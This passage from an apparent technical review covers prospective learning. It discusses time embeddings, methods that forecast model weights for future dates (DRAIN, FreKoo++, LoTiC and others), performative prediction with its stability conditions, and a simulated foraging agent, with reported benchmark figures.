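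The time-aware network was also the only one that received the date. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, by Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), helps separate the effect of this advantage from that of the training method. They trained a time-aware network online, using each example once, on a version of the problem with blocks of ten steps. It reached the same accuracy as a network trained repeatedly on stored data, but needed nearly ten times as many examples as the other network's 250 or so. Online training is slow here, but it can learn the schedule if the date is an input.

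A more serious concern is that the embedding already contains the true period. If a learner had to estimate the period, a small error would eventually ruin its forecasts. If it estimated the block length as 20.1 steps instead of 20, for example, after 200 blocks it would be a whole block out of step and every forecast would be wrong. As the drift continued, its error would average 50% over the infinite future. The learner avoids this problem here because it chooses from a short list of periods that includes all the regular cycles in these experiments, which last 10, 20 or 40 steps. A network could build some cycles that aren't on the list by combining waves, but that is harder.

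Supplying the period is reasonable for many applications, because people already know the lengths of a day, a week and a year. But fraud campaigns and fashions have no known period. Hedge with 200 candidate schedules would have been a stronger competitor, since it also receives possible patterns but has to identify the right one from the labels.

The details of the time embedding also mattered. On MNIST, the frequencies used in the original transformer gave poor results because many of the waves change very slowly. On CIFAR-10, attaching the embedding to the image instead of adding it after the convolutional layers raised the risk by almost 20 points. Developers can compare such choices by training on earlier dates and validating on later ones, but this leaves less of the history for training.

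### Sines for cycles, polynomials for trends

Bai and colleagues also tested a problem that never repeats. The inputs form two groups on either side of a steadily moving boundary, and the label depends on the side. They compared sine features with polynomial features (t, t², t³ and so on).

The polynomial features worked on the moving boundary and failed on the repeating labels, while the sine features did the opposite. Sines stay between −1 and 1, so they are poorly suited to a boundary that keeps moving away. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, and a standard network built on polynomial features can likewise switch its answer for a given input only a limited number of times. The network can fit every switch in the training data, but it eventually stops switching, so its long-run error on the repeating labels is 50%.

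A developer who doesn't know the pattern could supply both kinds of feature. The network would then have to learn their weights from past data, but several combinations might fit that data equally well. Polynomial terms also become very large beyond the training dates, so the wrong term can dominate later predictions even if its weight is small. De Silva suggests selecting from a library of embeddings or learning one with the rest of the network, and leaves open whether a universal embedding exists.

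Other parts of the set-up mattered less. Bai and colleagues let the number of examples per step vary at random around an average of one. This left about 37% of steps empty, but the time-aware network still learned the cycle. Gradient-boosted decision trees with sine features learned faster than the neural network, even with two irrelevant inputs added. Trees would do badly with the raw date as input, because they split on thresholds and would treat all future dates alike.

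### Llama and Gemma on sequences of 0s and 1s

De Silva and colleagues also tested whether two small language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, could forecast such sequences without special training. Each prompt described the type of process, listed up to 100 outcomes and asked for the 20 most likely next ones. The models' error did not fall when prompts listed more outcomes, even when the data were iid.

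The models may have had trouble with the format as well as with forecasting. If 75% of outcomes are 1, the best answer is twenty 1s, with an expected error of 25%. A realistic-looking sequence with 75% 1s would have an expected error of 37.5%. When asked to generate outcomes with 75% 1s, the models gave the digit 1 an average probability of about 50%, varying between 0 and 1 depending on the preceding digits.

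The Markov test also left little room for improvement. If the label flips with probability 90% at each step, even the best possible forecaster gets about 40% of the next 20 labels wrong.

In less formal trials, ChatGPT answered correctly for iid data but did poorly on alternating and Markov sequences. De Silva and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps may have helped with the iid data. GPT-4o and Gemini described a correct procedure for the Markov sequence but did not complete it. De Silva and colleagues say their experiments do not settle whether language models can learn prospectively. The Llama and Gemma results come from small models from 2023 and 2024 that answered directly, without working through the problem or running code. These results are also weak evidence against training by next-symbol prediction, because Genewein and colleagues found that networks trained this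 way could learn regular switching times when those appeared in their training sequences.

### "Time is cheap"

De Silva sums up the thesis as "time is cheap", because adding the date as an input is a trivial change that can turn chance performance into near-perfect prediction.

However, a network may need many cycles of data before the date becomes useful. The network needed about 400 steps, or ten full cycles, to learn the alternating labels. For a yearly pattern, ten cycles take ten years. More examples per day would reduce the noise within each year but would not show whether the pattern repeats. The developer also needs a suitable embedding, which De Silva acknowledges is "not a free lunch".

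Dates can also mislead a model. If a hospital replaced its scanner and changed its admission policy in the same month, the date would separate old records from new but not show which change mattered. The model might then mistake a one-time shift for a trend and extrapolate it. Researchers have to test case by case whether adding dates helps on natural data.

### Are other kinds of learning special cases?

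According to De Silva's thesis, prospective learning includes iid, online, continual and reinforcement learning, domain adaptation and meta-learning as special cases. In an earlier position paper, De Silva and colleagues left verifying such connections to future work. The thesis describes each approach in terms of stochastic processes, but this does not establish that the older guarantees follow from the new theorem.

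The claim fits iid learning best, since iid data come from a process whose distribution never changes. But the general theorem for prospective ERM does not include the older finite-class bound. That bound holds for every distribution and gives a sufficient number of examples, while the theorem covers a finite family of processes and gives no such number.

Meta-learning also partly fits the prospective framework, as the case where tasks are drawn independently and there is nothing to forecast. But MAML adapts after seeing a few labels from a new task, whereas prospective risk is measured on predictors chosen before those labels arrive. Domain adaptation differs too, because it uses unlabelled inputs from the target, which the basic prospective learner does not receive. Hanneke's self-adaptive setting is closer to prospective learning.

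Continual learning usually rewards accuracy on old tasks even if they never return, but prospective risk counts only future losses. Online learning differs from prospective learning in its measure of success, which is regret, and in its assumptions, since a regret bound can hold for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. De Silva's thesis calls the two complementary, which is a reasonable description.

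## Forecasting a model's parameters for future dates

A network that receives the date as an input can change its answers over time, but ordinary training does little to control what it does after the last training date. Research on temporal domain generalisation addresses this problem for data that arrive in dated environments, such as one per year. The developer trains on environments 1 to T and needs good predictions in environment T + 1 or later, with no data from it, labelled or unlabelled. Ordinary domain generalisation treats the environments as an unordered set, but temporal methods use their order as the main evidence of how the data will change. Many of these methods forecast the model's parameters (weights) by estimating how they changed between past dates and extrapolating that change.

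### Gradient interpolation

Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, start from a common routine, in which a company retrains a model every 48 hours or so and uses it until the next retraining. Such a model only ever meets data slightly newer than its training data, so they train it for that period. Their network F(x, t) takes the date t as an input, and its activation functions also depend on the date. Since ERM could fit each training date separately, they add a second loss:

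$$\ell\big(y,F(x,t)\big)+\lambda\max_{|\delta|<\Delta}\ell\Big(y,\;F(x,t-\delta)+\delta\,\frac{\partial F(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t}\Big)$$

The second term uses the network's output and slope at a nearby date, t − δ, to extrapolate linearly to t, and compares the result with the true label. Training searches for the δ between −Δ and Δ that gives the largest loss. When δ is negative, t − δ is later than t, so the term also constrains the network just beyond the last training date.

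In a small example, every feature is 0 or 1 and agrees with the label with some probability. The first agrees 60%, 70% and 80% of the time at the three training dates. The second always agrees 60% of the time, and each of the others agrees 99% of the time at one date and 50% at the rest. ERM relies on whichever feature is best at each date, so it reaches 99% accuracy in training but only 49.5% at the fourth date. Gradient interpolation reaches 70.9%, because its straight-line test penalises a weight that jumps up for one date but not one that rises steadily. Penalising all change over time gives only 47.4%, since this also flattens the useful trend. All three fall short of the 90% that the first feature alone would give at the fourth date.

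Much of the benefit can come from making the network depend on the date. On two moon-shaped groups of points that rotate by 18° per environment, a network that did not use the date had an error of 22.4%. The date-dependent network had an error of 4.1% with ordinary training and 3.5% with the extra loss. On rotating handwritten digits, the corresponding errors were 18.6%, 10.3% and 7.7%.

### Generating the next set of weights

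Gradient interpolation smooths a network's output, whereas DRAIN generates a complete new set of weights for each date. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduced the method. A recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) outputs the weights of a predictor for the first environment, and training adjusts the recurrent network to reduce that predictor's loss. The recurrent network then takes those weights as input and outputs the weights for the second environment, and so on. After environment T, one more step gives the weights for T + 1. DRAIN also adds a share of the last few sets of weights to each new one to retain information from older environments. Without this addition, its error on the rotating moons rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

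The weight generator needs more parameters as the predictor gets larger. If the generator's last hidden layer has 500 units, each predictor weight it generates adds 500 parameters to the generator.

DRAIN moves in fixed steps, so it is poorly suited to records with irregular dates. Koodos, a method from 2024, works in continuous time. As Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Koodos compresses the weights for each date into a shorter list of numbers, z, learns how z moves, and decodes future values of z into weights. It relies on an idea from Koopman theory, that a complicated movement can become linear in suitable coordinates. If z obeys dz/dt = Kz for some matrix K, then

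$$z(t+s)=e^{Ks}z(t)$$

and the same K gives a forecast for any gap s, whether three days or three years.

Weights estimated from limited data also contain noise, which a forecast should not extend. FreKoo uses a Fourier transform to split the path of the weights into waves of different frequencies. It extends the strongest ones, which tend to be trends and long cycles, and only smooths the rest. The transform requires evenly spaced dates and a threshold set by hand. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, remove both requirements by writing the path as a sum of learned waves:

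$$z(t)=\sum_k e^{\sigma_k t}\big(a_k\cos\omega_k t-b_k\sin\omega_k t\big)$$

Here ω_k sets the frequency of wave k, and σ_k determines whether it grows or fades. When ω_k = 0, the term rises or declines smoothly. FreKoo++ learns how strongly to treat each wave as persistent. It extends the slow, persistent waves to the target date and freezes the others at their last observed values. It also penalises persistent waves that grow, because a small error in a growing wave increases exponentially with the time to the target date.

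The table gives error rates one environment ahead, as Yu and colleagues report them.

| Method | Rotating moons | Rotating digits | Electricity demand | News popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all past data | 22.4% | 18.6% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Latest environment only | 14.9% | 17.2% | 25.8% | 36.0% |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 16.9% | 36.4% |
| DRAIN | 3.2% | 7.5% | 12.7% | 38.3% |
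| Koodos | 1.3% | 7.0% | – | 33.5% |
| FreKoo | 1.0% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 32.3% |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.1% | 31.1% |

The gains are largest for the two artificial rotations. On the news data, which drift very little, gradient interpolation and DRAIN did worse than ERM. Bai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, DRAIN has lower error than ERM trained on all past data, so those assumptions cannot hold for the news data.

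The methods differ more when they forecast further ahead from irregularly spaced dates. On a version of the rotating moons dataset built to test this, DRAIN had an error of 53.2%, far worse than ERM's 13.5%, while Koodos had 2.8% and FreKoo++ 1.3%. The gains over ERM were smaller on the yearbook photos from Wild-Time, which have real dates. ERM had an error of 8.6% there, Koodos 6.6% and FreKoo++ 5.4%.

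### Averaging dated experts

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, use a forecast only to decide how to mix existing models. Their method, TEA, first trains a base model on all past data. It then fine-tunes this model on one environment after another, from the latest back to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes. This produces one "expert" for each date. TEA next finds the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most, and uses a standard time-series model to forecast a position along each direction. If expert i lies at distance d_i from the forecast, its share of the final average is proportional to

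$$(d_{\max}-d_i)^r$$

where d_max is the largest distance. With distances of 1, 2 and 3 and r = 1, the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. With r = 5, the nearest expert gets 97%. The result always lies between the experts, so an inaccurate forecast does limited harm, but TEA cannot follow a trend beyond them.

Across seven image and text data sets, TEA's average accuracy on later environments was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for ERM. The latest expert alone reached 74.1% and an equal average of all the experts reached 74.6%, so the forecast added just over one point to the equal average. Shuffling the training environments lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on the yearbook photos and 1.6 on satellite images, a direct estimate of how much the order of the dates contributed. TEA outperformed gradient interpolation by a much wider margin, but on the five larger data sets the team ran that method without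 its fine-tuning stage, which would have taken too long.

### Extending a line of checkpoints

Madaan and colleagues, who measured how quickly a language model trained once falls behind, also tested whether past weights can be used to prevent this. In their setting, a developer fine-tunes the same model on each new period and keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but none of the old data. One option is to interpolate, for example by averaging the checkpoints or by shrinking all the latest weights slightly towards zero. The other is to extrapolate from the latest two:

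$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

Here Δt is the time between the checkpoints and α is the step size. The chosen α is the value that would have worked best for the previous forecast, so finding it requires no future data.

The study used models with 70 million and 770 million parameters for two tasks, news text and news summaries, and smaller networks for four Wild-Time tasks. The table shows average accuracy on the Wild-Time tasks over the next three to ten years, depending on the task.

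| Method | Yearbook photos | News headlines | Research papers | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Latest checkpoint, shrunk | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of checkpoints | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| ERM on all data so far | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

(The 12.5% may be a misprint, because the worst-case accuracy reported for the same runs is higher, at 14.7%.)

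No method, including IRM, group DRO and EWC, consistently beat the latest checkpoint, which came within half a point of the best result on all four tasks. Shrinking the weights helped a little on the news tasks. Over two future years of news summaries, perplexity was 7.56 with shrinking, 7.58 for the latest checkpoint and 9.27 with extrapolation. Repeated fine-tuning makes the weights grow, and Madaan and colleagues suggest that shrinking them reduces overconfidence.

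Setting α to zero returns the latest checkpoint, so extrapolation probably lost accuracy because steps that suited one period failed in the next. Even when the researchers chose α for news summaries using future data, its best value fluctuated and was sometimes negative, which means moving the parameters backwards.

The alternating-label problem is a case where a backward step is right. Here each block counts as an environment, and the model has a single weight, which should be +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. After a block of task 2, the last change was −2, so a full step forward gives −3 and every prediction in the next block is wrong. With α = −1, the formula gives +1 and every prediction is right. Tuning on past blocks would find such a value because the same step works at every switch, whereas no single step kept working in the news data.

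### One function, many sets of weights

Extrapolation also assumes that the change in the weights reflects a change in the data. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs

$$v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

In January, training produces w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), so the output is x. In February the correct rule is the same, but a new training run produces the two units in the opposite order, with w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. Averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the network always outputs 0. Extending the change from January to February by another month, to March, gives w = (−3, 3) and v = (−3, 3), and the output becomes 9x. This forecast is nine times too large, although nothing in the data changed. A layer of ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and there are other ways to change the weights without changing the output.

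Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data whose true rule was linear and changed smoothly over time. A linear model has only one correct set of weights at each date, and extrapolating those weights gave accurate forecasts. A neural network fitted the data equally well when trained on each date, but extrapolating its weights gave poor forecasts.

Starting each training run from the previous checkpoint keeps the units in roughly the same order. This made the parameter paths much smoother and improved every method on news text, but extrapolation still performed worse than the latest checkpoint. The training procedure can also make a path smooth, as with the growing weights, and extrapolating that part of the movement does not help.

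### Evolving a small core

LoTiC, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, avoids comparing separately trained models. It takes LoRA's low-rank correction BA and inserts a small square matrix between B and A:

$$\Delta W(t)=B\,F_t\,A,\qquad F_t=e^{tM}$$

Training fits B, A and M to all past environments together, and they are the same at all dates. Only the core F_t changes. Another choice of B and A could produce the same corrections with different numbers in the core, but it would alter the core in the same way at every date, so it could not make an unchanging core appear to change. With a rank of 8, M has 64 entries, which adds 6,144 parameters to the 4.7 million that LoRA already trains for an 8-billion-parameter model with 96 adapted matrices. By contrast, applying DRAIN to the LoRA weights of a much smaller model, DistilBERT, multiplied the number of trainable parameters by 514.

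The form of the core matters. If

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix}$$

then e^{tM} is a rotation by the angle at. A core with a = 18° therefore turns by 18° per environment, exactly like the data in the controlled tests. A core of this size could also represent the alternating labels, by turning 180° per block. A core with a single entry could not, because e^{tM} would then always be positive.

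LoTiC ranked first in 14 of 15 combinations of data set and pretrained model. Five of these combinations used artificial rotations, with 15 environments for training and the next five for testing. On the rotating moons, LoTiC's error was below 3% with all three models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.9%, compared with 12.7% for training on only the latest environment and 21.8% for ERM. On the rotating digits, LoTiC's error was 8.6% with one image model and 7.3% with a larger one, compared with 18.7% and 15.5% for the best competitor.

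The other ten combinations used natural data. The table gives error rates for the first three tasks and an overlap score (ROUGE-L, where higher is better) for predicting the next sentence of a news story.

| Task | Pretrained model | ERM | Sequential fine-tuning | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | DINOv2-B | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Yearbook photos | DINOv2-L | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
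| News headlines | DistilBERT | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| News headlines | Qwen3 0.6B | 30.7% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| News headlines | LLaMA-3 8B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Research papers | DistilBERT | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Research papers | Qwen3 0.6B | 53.2% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| Research papers | LLaMA-3 8B | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Next news sentence | Qwen3 0.6B | 11.4 | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Next news sentence | LLaMA-3 8B | 12.2 | 11.5 | 14.3 |

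Sequential fine-tuning corresponds to the latest checkpoint in the study by Madaan and colleagues. LoTiC beat sequential fine-tuning in nine of the ten cases, but by much less than on the rotations. With the largest model, LoTiC was 0.5 points better on headlines, about the size of the variation between runs, and 0.8 points worse on research papers.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Madaan and colleagues extrapolated by doing arithmetic on finished checkpoints, without access to old data. They judged DRAIN and Koodos too resource-intensive for large models and did not run them. LoTiC has all the past data and learns how the parameters change while fitting that data, so the poor results for checkpoint extrapolation don't rule out LoTiC's gains.

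Cai and colleagues partly confirm the earlier result. When they applied older forecasting methods to complete LoRA adapters, the error on rotating digits was 61.8% for DRAIN, 61.3% for Koodos and 28.7% for FreKoo, compared with 20.0% for ERM. These adapted versions may also be weak baselines. The adapted Koodos had an error of 11.9% on rotating moons, while the original method had an error of 2.8% on the irregular version of that problem.

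Much of LoTiC's advantage on the controlled tests comes from how regularly the data change. With fifteen environments that each turn by 18°, it has ample data to learn the rule, and its core can represent that rule. The news headline data have only four training years and follow no fixed rule, so there is much less to extrapolate.

The evaluations differ too. Madaan and colleagues made forecasts from many starting dates and tuned α on simulated forecasts. Cai and colleagues tuned on held-out data from the training period, and used one cut-off date per data set with three random seeds. Using several seeds shows how much training varies, but not how much the results depend on the cut-off date, which was 1969 for the yearbook photos. The ranking of the simple baselines also differs between studies. On the yearbook photos, sequential fine-tuning beat ERM by 2.1 points in Cai and colleagues' tests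 but lost to it by 2.4 points in those of Yu and colleagues, who used a different set-up. LoTiC's lead over sequential fine-tuning with the smaller image model was also 2.4 points.

It is therefore still unclear whether forecasting causes LoTiC's gains on natural data. The gains might instead come from making better use of old data while adapting to the latest date. None of Cai and colleagues' ablations separates these two explanations, but freezing the core at its last training value would.

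A decisive comparison would give every method the same pretrained model, past data, computing time and number of tuning trials, and allow tuning only on simulated forecasts from earlier dates. It would test three versions of LoTiC (with the core extended, with the core frozen, and with training dates shuffled) alongside sequential fine-tuning that replays old examples. Each method would forecast over the same horizons from many cut-off dates. If the extended core beat the frozen one from most cut-off dates, the forecast itself would be useful. If both beat sequential fine-tuning by the same amount, the benefit would come from how LoTiC uses past data.

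## When predictions change the data

The forecasting methods so far assume that the deployed model does not affect how the data change. Lending often violates this assumption. If a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem and gave it its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*.

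Much earlier, economists had discussed forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely believed economic forecast would invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon countered that at least one forecast will come true even after publication if the forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so the forecast must equal the outcome somewhere in that range.

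### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here z is an example (input and label) and ℓ the loss. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model θ_S is the best one for the data that θ_S itself produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model:

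$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta E_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A developer can check whether a model is stable using only data from its own deployment. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to confirm the model is optimal, the developer must also know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

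An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how stable and optimal predictions can differ. A website predicts whether visitors will watch a video, and displays it more prominently to those who seem likely to. Without any change in prominence, 60% of one group would watch. Each percentage point the prediction is above 50% raises the true chance of watching by 0.375 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The stable prediction for this group is 66%, which is correct because 60% + 0.375 × 16 points = 66%. The optimal prediction is 90%, although only 75% of the group then watch. Its mean squared error is 0.210, compared with 0.224 for the stable prediction, because behaviour closer to certainty is easier to predict.

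Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing the loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". If the model predicted loan default instead of whether someone watches a video, the model with the lowest loss would push risky borrowers into default. "Optimal" refers only to the loss the developer chose, and prediction error does not include the harm to borrowers.

Accuracy is not a sufficient goal either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about (for example, 70% of the people given a 70% chance have the outcome) and still have the highest performative risk in its class.

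### When repeated retraining converges

The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain on the latest data. Suppose the mean outcome is 10 + 0.5θ when the deployed prediction is θ, and the loss is half the squared error. Starting from a prediction of 0, the mean outcome is 10, so retraining changes the prediction to 10. The mean then rises to 15, and further rounds give 17.5 and 18.75. The predictions approach 20, and the gap halves each round. If the learner has the formula for how the mean depends on θ, it can solve θ = 10 + 0.5θ and predict 20 without repeated retraining. If the noise around the mean is the same for every θ, 20 is also the optimal prediction.

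A learner that uses only the date would extend the mean's rise from 10 to 15 and forecast 20, which happens to be right. It would next forecast 25, but the mean would be 22.5. The learner should record its own past predictions as well as the dates. If the mean is known to be a straight-line function of the prediction, the results of deploying 0 and 10 are enough to find the line, apart from noise.

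Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance r, the distributions they produce differ by at most εr. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
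- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Moving an example, or the parameters, by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. A loss with γ > 0 is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and rises at least quadratically around it.

After k rounds, the distance to the stable model satisfies

$$\|\theta_k-\theta_S\|\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k\|\theta_0-\theta_S\|$$

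When the deployed parameters change by r, the data shift by at most εr, which changes the average gradient at the old minimum by at most βεr. If the curvature is at least γ, the new minimum is at most βεr/γ from the old one. So if εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before. In the numerical example, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 1, so the gap halves each round.

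If the mean outcome were instead 10 − 1.5θ, retraining from θ = 0 would give 10, −5, then 17.5, with ever wider swings around the stable value of 4. A learner given this formula could still solve for 4 directly.

Sometimes no stable model exists. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 if it is above, much as a road fills up whenever an app shows it as clear. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, and it is wrong every time. The outcomes alternate as regularly as in the alternating-label problem, but a learner that published forecasts based on that pattern would also be wrong every time. The best prediction is ½, which reduces the squared error from 1 to ¼.

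Stable and optimal models must be close together if people respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. They also simulated a bank whose applicants adjust features such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features slightly and diverged when they changed them a lot. The simulation used real credit records but generated the applicants' responses from a formula, so it tests the theorem but doesn't estimate ε for actual borrowers.

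### Measuring how people respond

Ordinary records often cannot show how a prediction affects the outcome. A bank's model, for example, gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded finances. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that this may make it impossible to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the finances.

Assigning predictions at random solves this. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give half of the cases a random prediction of 0 and the other half a prediction of 1, and test whether the outcomes differ. If the outcome occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, and s = α₀ + α₁, the number of cases they require per group at the usual 5% significance level is

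$$N=3.84\;\frac{s(2-s)}{2(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

For rates of 50% and 60%, this gives 190 cases per group, and for rates of 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,200. These figures are too low for planning a study, because at that size the test statistic only just reaches the threshold on average, and the test misses about half of such effects. Detecting 80% of them takes about twice as many cases. The test can also miss effects that cancel out, for example if a high risk score makes some borrowers more careful and pushes others into default.

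Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made to study how predictions change the data, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomly placed some recommendations on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that tests on random samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. Position is also only a rough substitute for a prediction. In medicine, this kind of test may be unethical, since it could mean assigning patients to palliative care at random.

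Fu, Jin and Liu studied a real feedback loop in house prices in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* They found that listings and sales respond to the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of a home's value, and that Zillow then quickly updates the estimates for that home and comparable ones. In their simulations, disturbances faded instead of building up, as in the example with a slope of 0.5. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, Zestimates benefit both buyers and sellers on average, but an estimate that is too low can reduce the sale price. The reduced price is closer to the estimate, so comparing the two can make the estimate look more accurate than it was.

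After deploying different versions of a model, a developer can fit a formula for how people respond and choose the model that would do best if the formula were right. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this "plug-in" approach and extends the theory to several competing predictors. The approach is efficient if the formula fits, but people may respond in ways the formula doesn't capture.

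Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, split the effect of changing a model into two parts instead of fitting a formula for people's response. The first is the change in loss on the current population, which the developer can measure without a new deployment by scoring existing examples with the changed model. The second is the effect of people's response, which they estimate by deploying slightly altered versions of the model. They then try a step and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the two agree well enough, they accept the step and may allow a larger one next time. Otherwise they go back and try a smaller one.

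In the paper's experiments, fitting a formula for the response took fewer samples when the formula was correct, but the new method still worked when no fixed formula described the response well. Each step of the new method requires one deployment of the current model, one for each parameter and one for the candidate, so a model with ten parameters needs 12. Even a dozen steps would be impractical for a bank that waits a year to see who defaults. Under the paper's bound, halving the permitted error can require up to 64 times as many samples. The method is also guaranteed only to approach a point where the slope of the performative risk is nearly zero, which may not be the best model overall.

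In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how well models generalise when their predictions affect the training data, the later data or both. They find that the more a model changes the data, the less it can learn from them. They illustrate the bounds with a study of using predictions to assign unemployed people to job training, based on German labour records from 1975 to 2017.

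### A forager with two patches

A predictor affects the world only through people's reactions, whereas an agent also acts directly. De Silva extends prospective risk to agents and tests the idea with a simulated forager. The forager lives on a line of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with food patches at positions 1 and 5. At each step it moves one position left or right, or stays. For the first ten steps, the first patch provides a reward that starts high and decays, while the second provides nothing. The patches then swap roles every ten steps. The forager sees only the reward at its current position.

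Moving between patches takes four steps, so the best forager leaves the first patch before it is empty. If it leaves after step 7, it reaches the second patch at step 11, when the reward there peaks, and misses only the three smallest rewards at the first. A forager that waits until it finds the first patch empty at step 11 reaches the second at step 15 and misses the four largest rewards there.

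De Silva's prospective controller learns two functions of position and time. One predicts the immediate reward, including at positions the forager did not visit, and the other predicts the total discounted reward from then on. At each step, the controller uses these predictions to score all 729 possible sequences of six moves, then makes the first move of the highest-scoring one.

The comparison used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with and without the time as an input. De Silva measured regret as the share of the best possible forager's reward that an agent failed to collect.

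| Method | Steps to reach near-zero regret |
|---|---|
| Prospective controller | About 100 |
| Reinforcement learning with time as an input | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning without time | Never |

After 50,000 training steps, one of the agents without time as an input stayed at position 1 throughout a 100-step test. It received only its position as input, so it could not learn that the value of staying depended on the time. In an earlier, preliminary experiment by Bai and colleagues, a prospective forager also outperformed a standard reinforcement learning agent.

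The results show that an agent can need the date to act well, and that planning with learned predictions can take far less experience than standard reinforcement learning. They don't show that the prospective framework itself caused the speed-up, because the controller was also given the rules of movement and could work out where any sequence of moves would lead. The three competing algorithms do not plan with such rules. A fairer comparison would use a reinforcement learning method that also plans with known rules and receives the time.

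Planning seems to matter most. The controller did almost as well without the function for long-term reward, but did poorly without the function for immediate reward. This may be specific to the layout, since a six-move plan is long enough to reach the other patch. If the patches were ten steps apart, the plan would be too short, and the planner would have to rely on the long-term function.

The environment is also perfectly regular, and the time embedding, like the one used in the prediction experiments, includes a wave that repeats every 20 steps. A patch decays at the same rate whether or not the forager is eating there, so the forager's moves affect only where it is and what it sees. An environment where eating depleted the patch would test whether the controller can also learn the effects of its own actions.

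### Learning in a single life

Standard reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes. After each one, the environment returns to a starting state, and the agent can try something else. De Silva's forager is never reset. If it leaves a patch at step 7, it never finds out what it would have collected by staying until step 8 of that cycle. It can only estimate this from other cycles, and the estimate is good only if the cycles are alike.

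Exploration also sacrifices more reward when an agent has only a single life, because every experiment uses up time it could have spent collecting rewards. An episodic agent can try bad strategies for thousands of episodes before anyone relies on it. If a 20-step cycle were a year, the prospective controller would need about five years (100 steps), and the other methods would need between 50 and 5,000 years (1,000 to 100,000 steps).

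Practising in a simulator reduces real-world losses during learning, but the agent may learn the wrong goal, as in the CoinRun experiments. De Silva's theorem for control guarantees only that performance approaches the best possible in the long run, and it does not limit the losses along the way. In the foraging task those losses are mild, because the forager can always walk back within six steps. They can be more serious when an action cannot be undone, as when a bank's interest rates drive a borrower into default.
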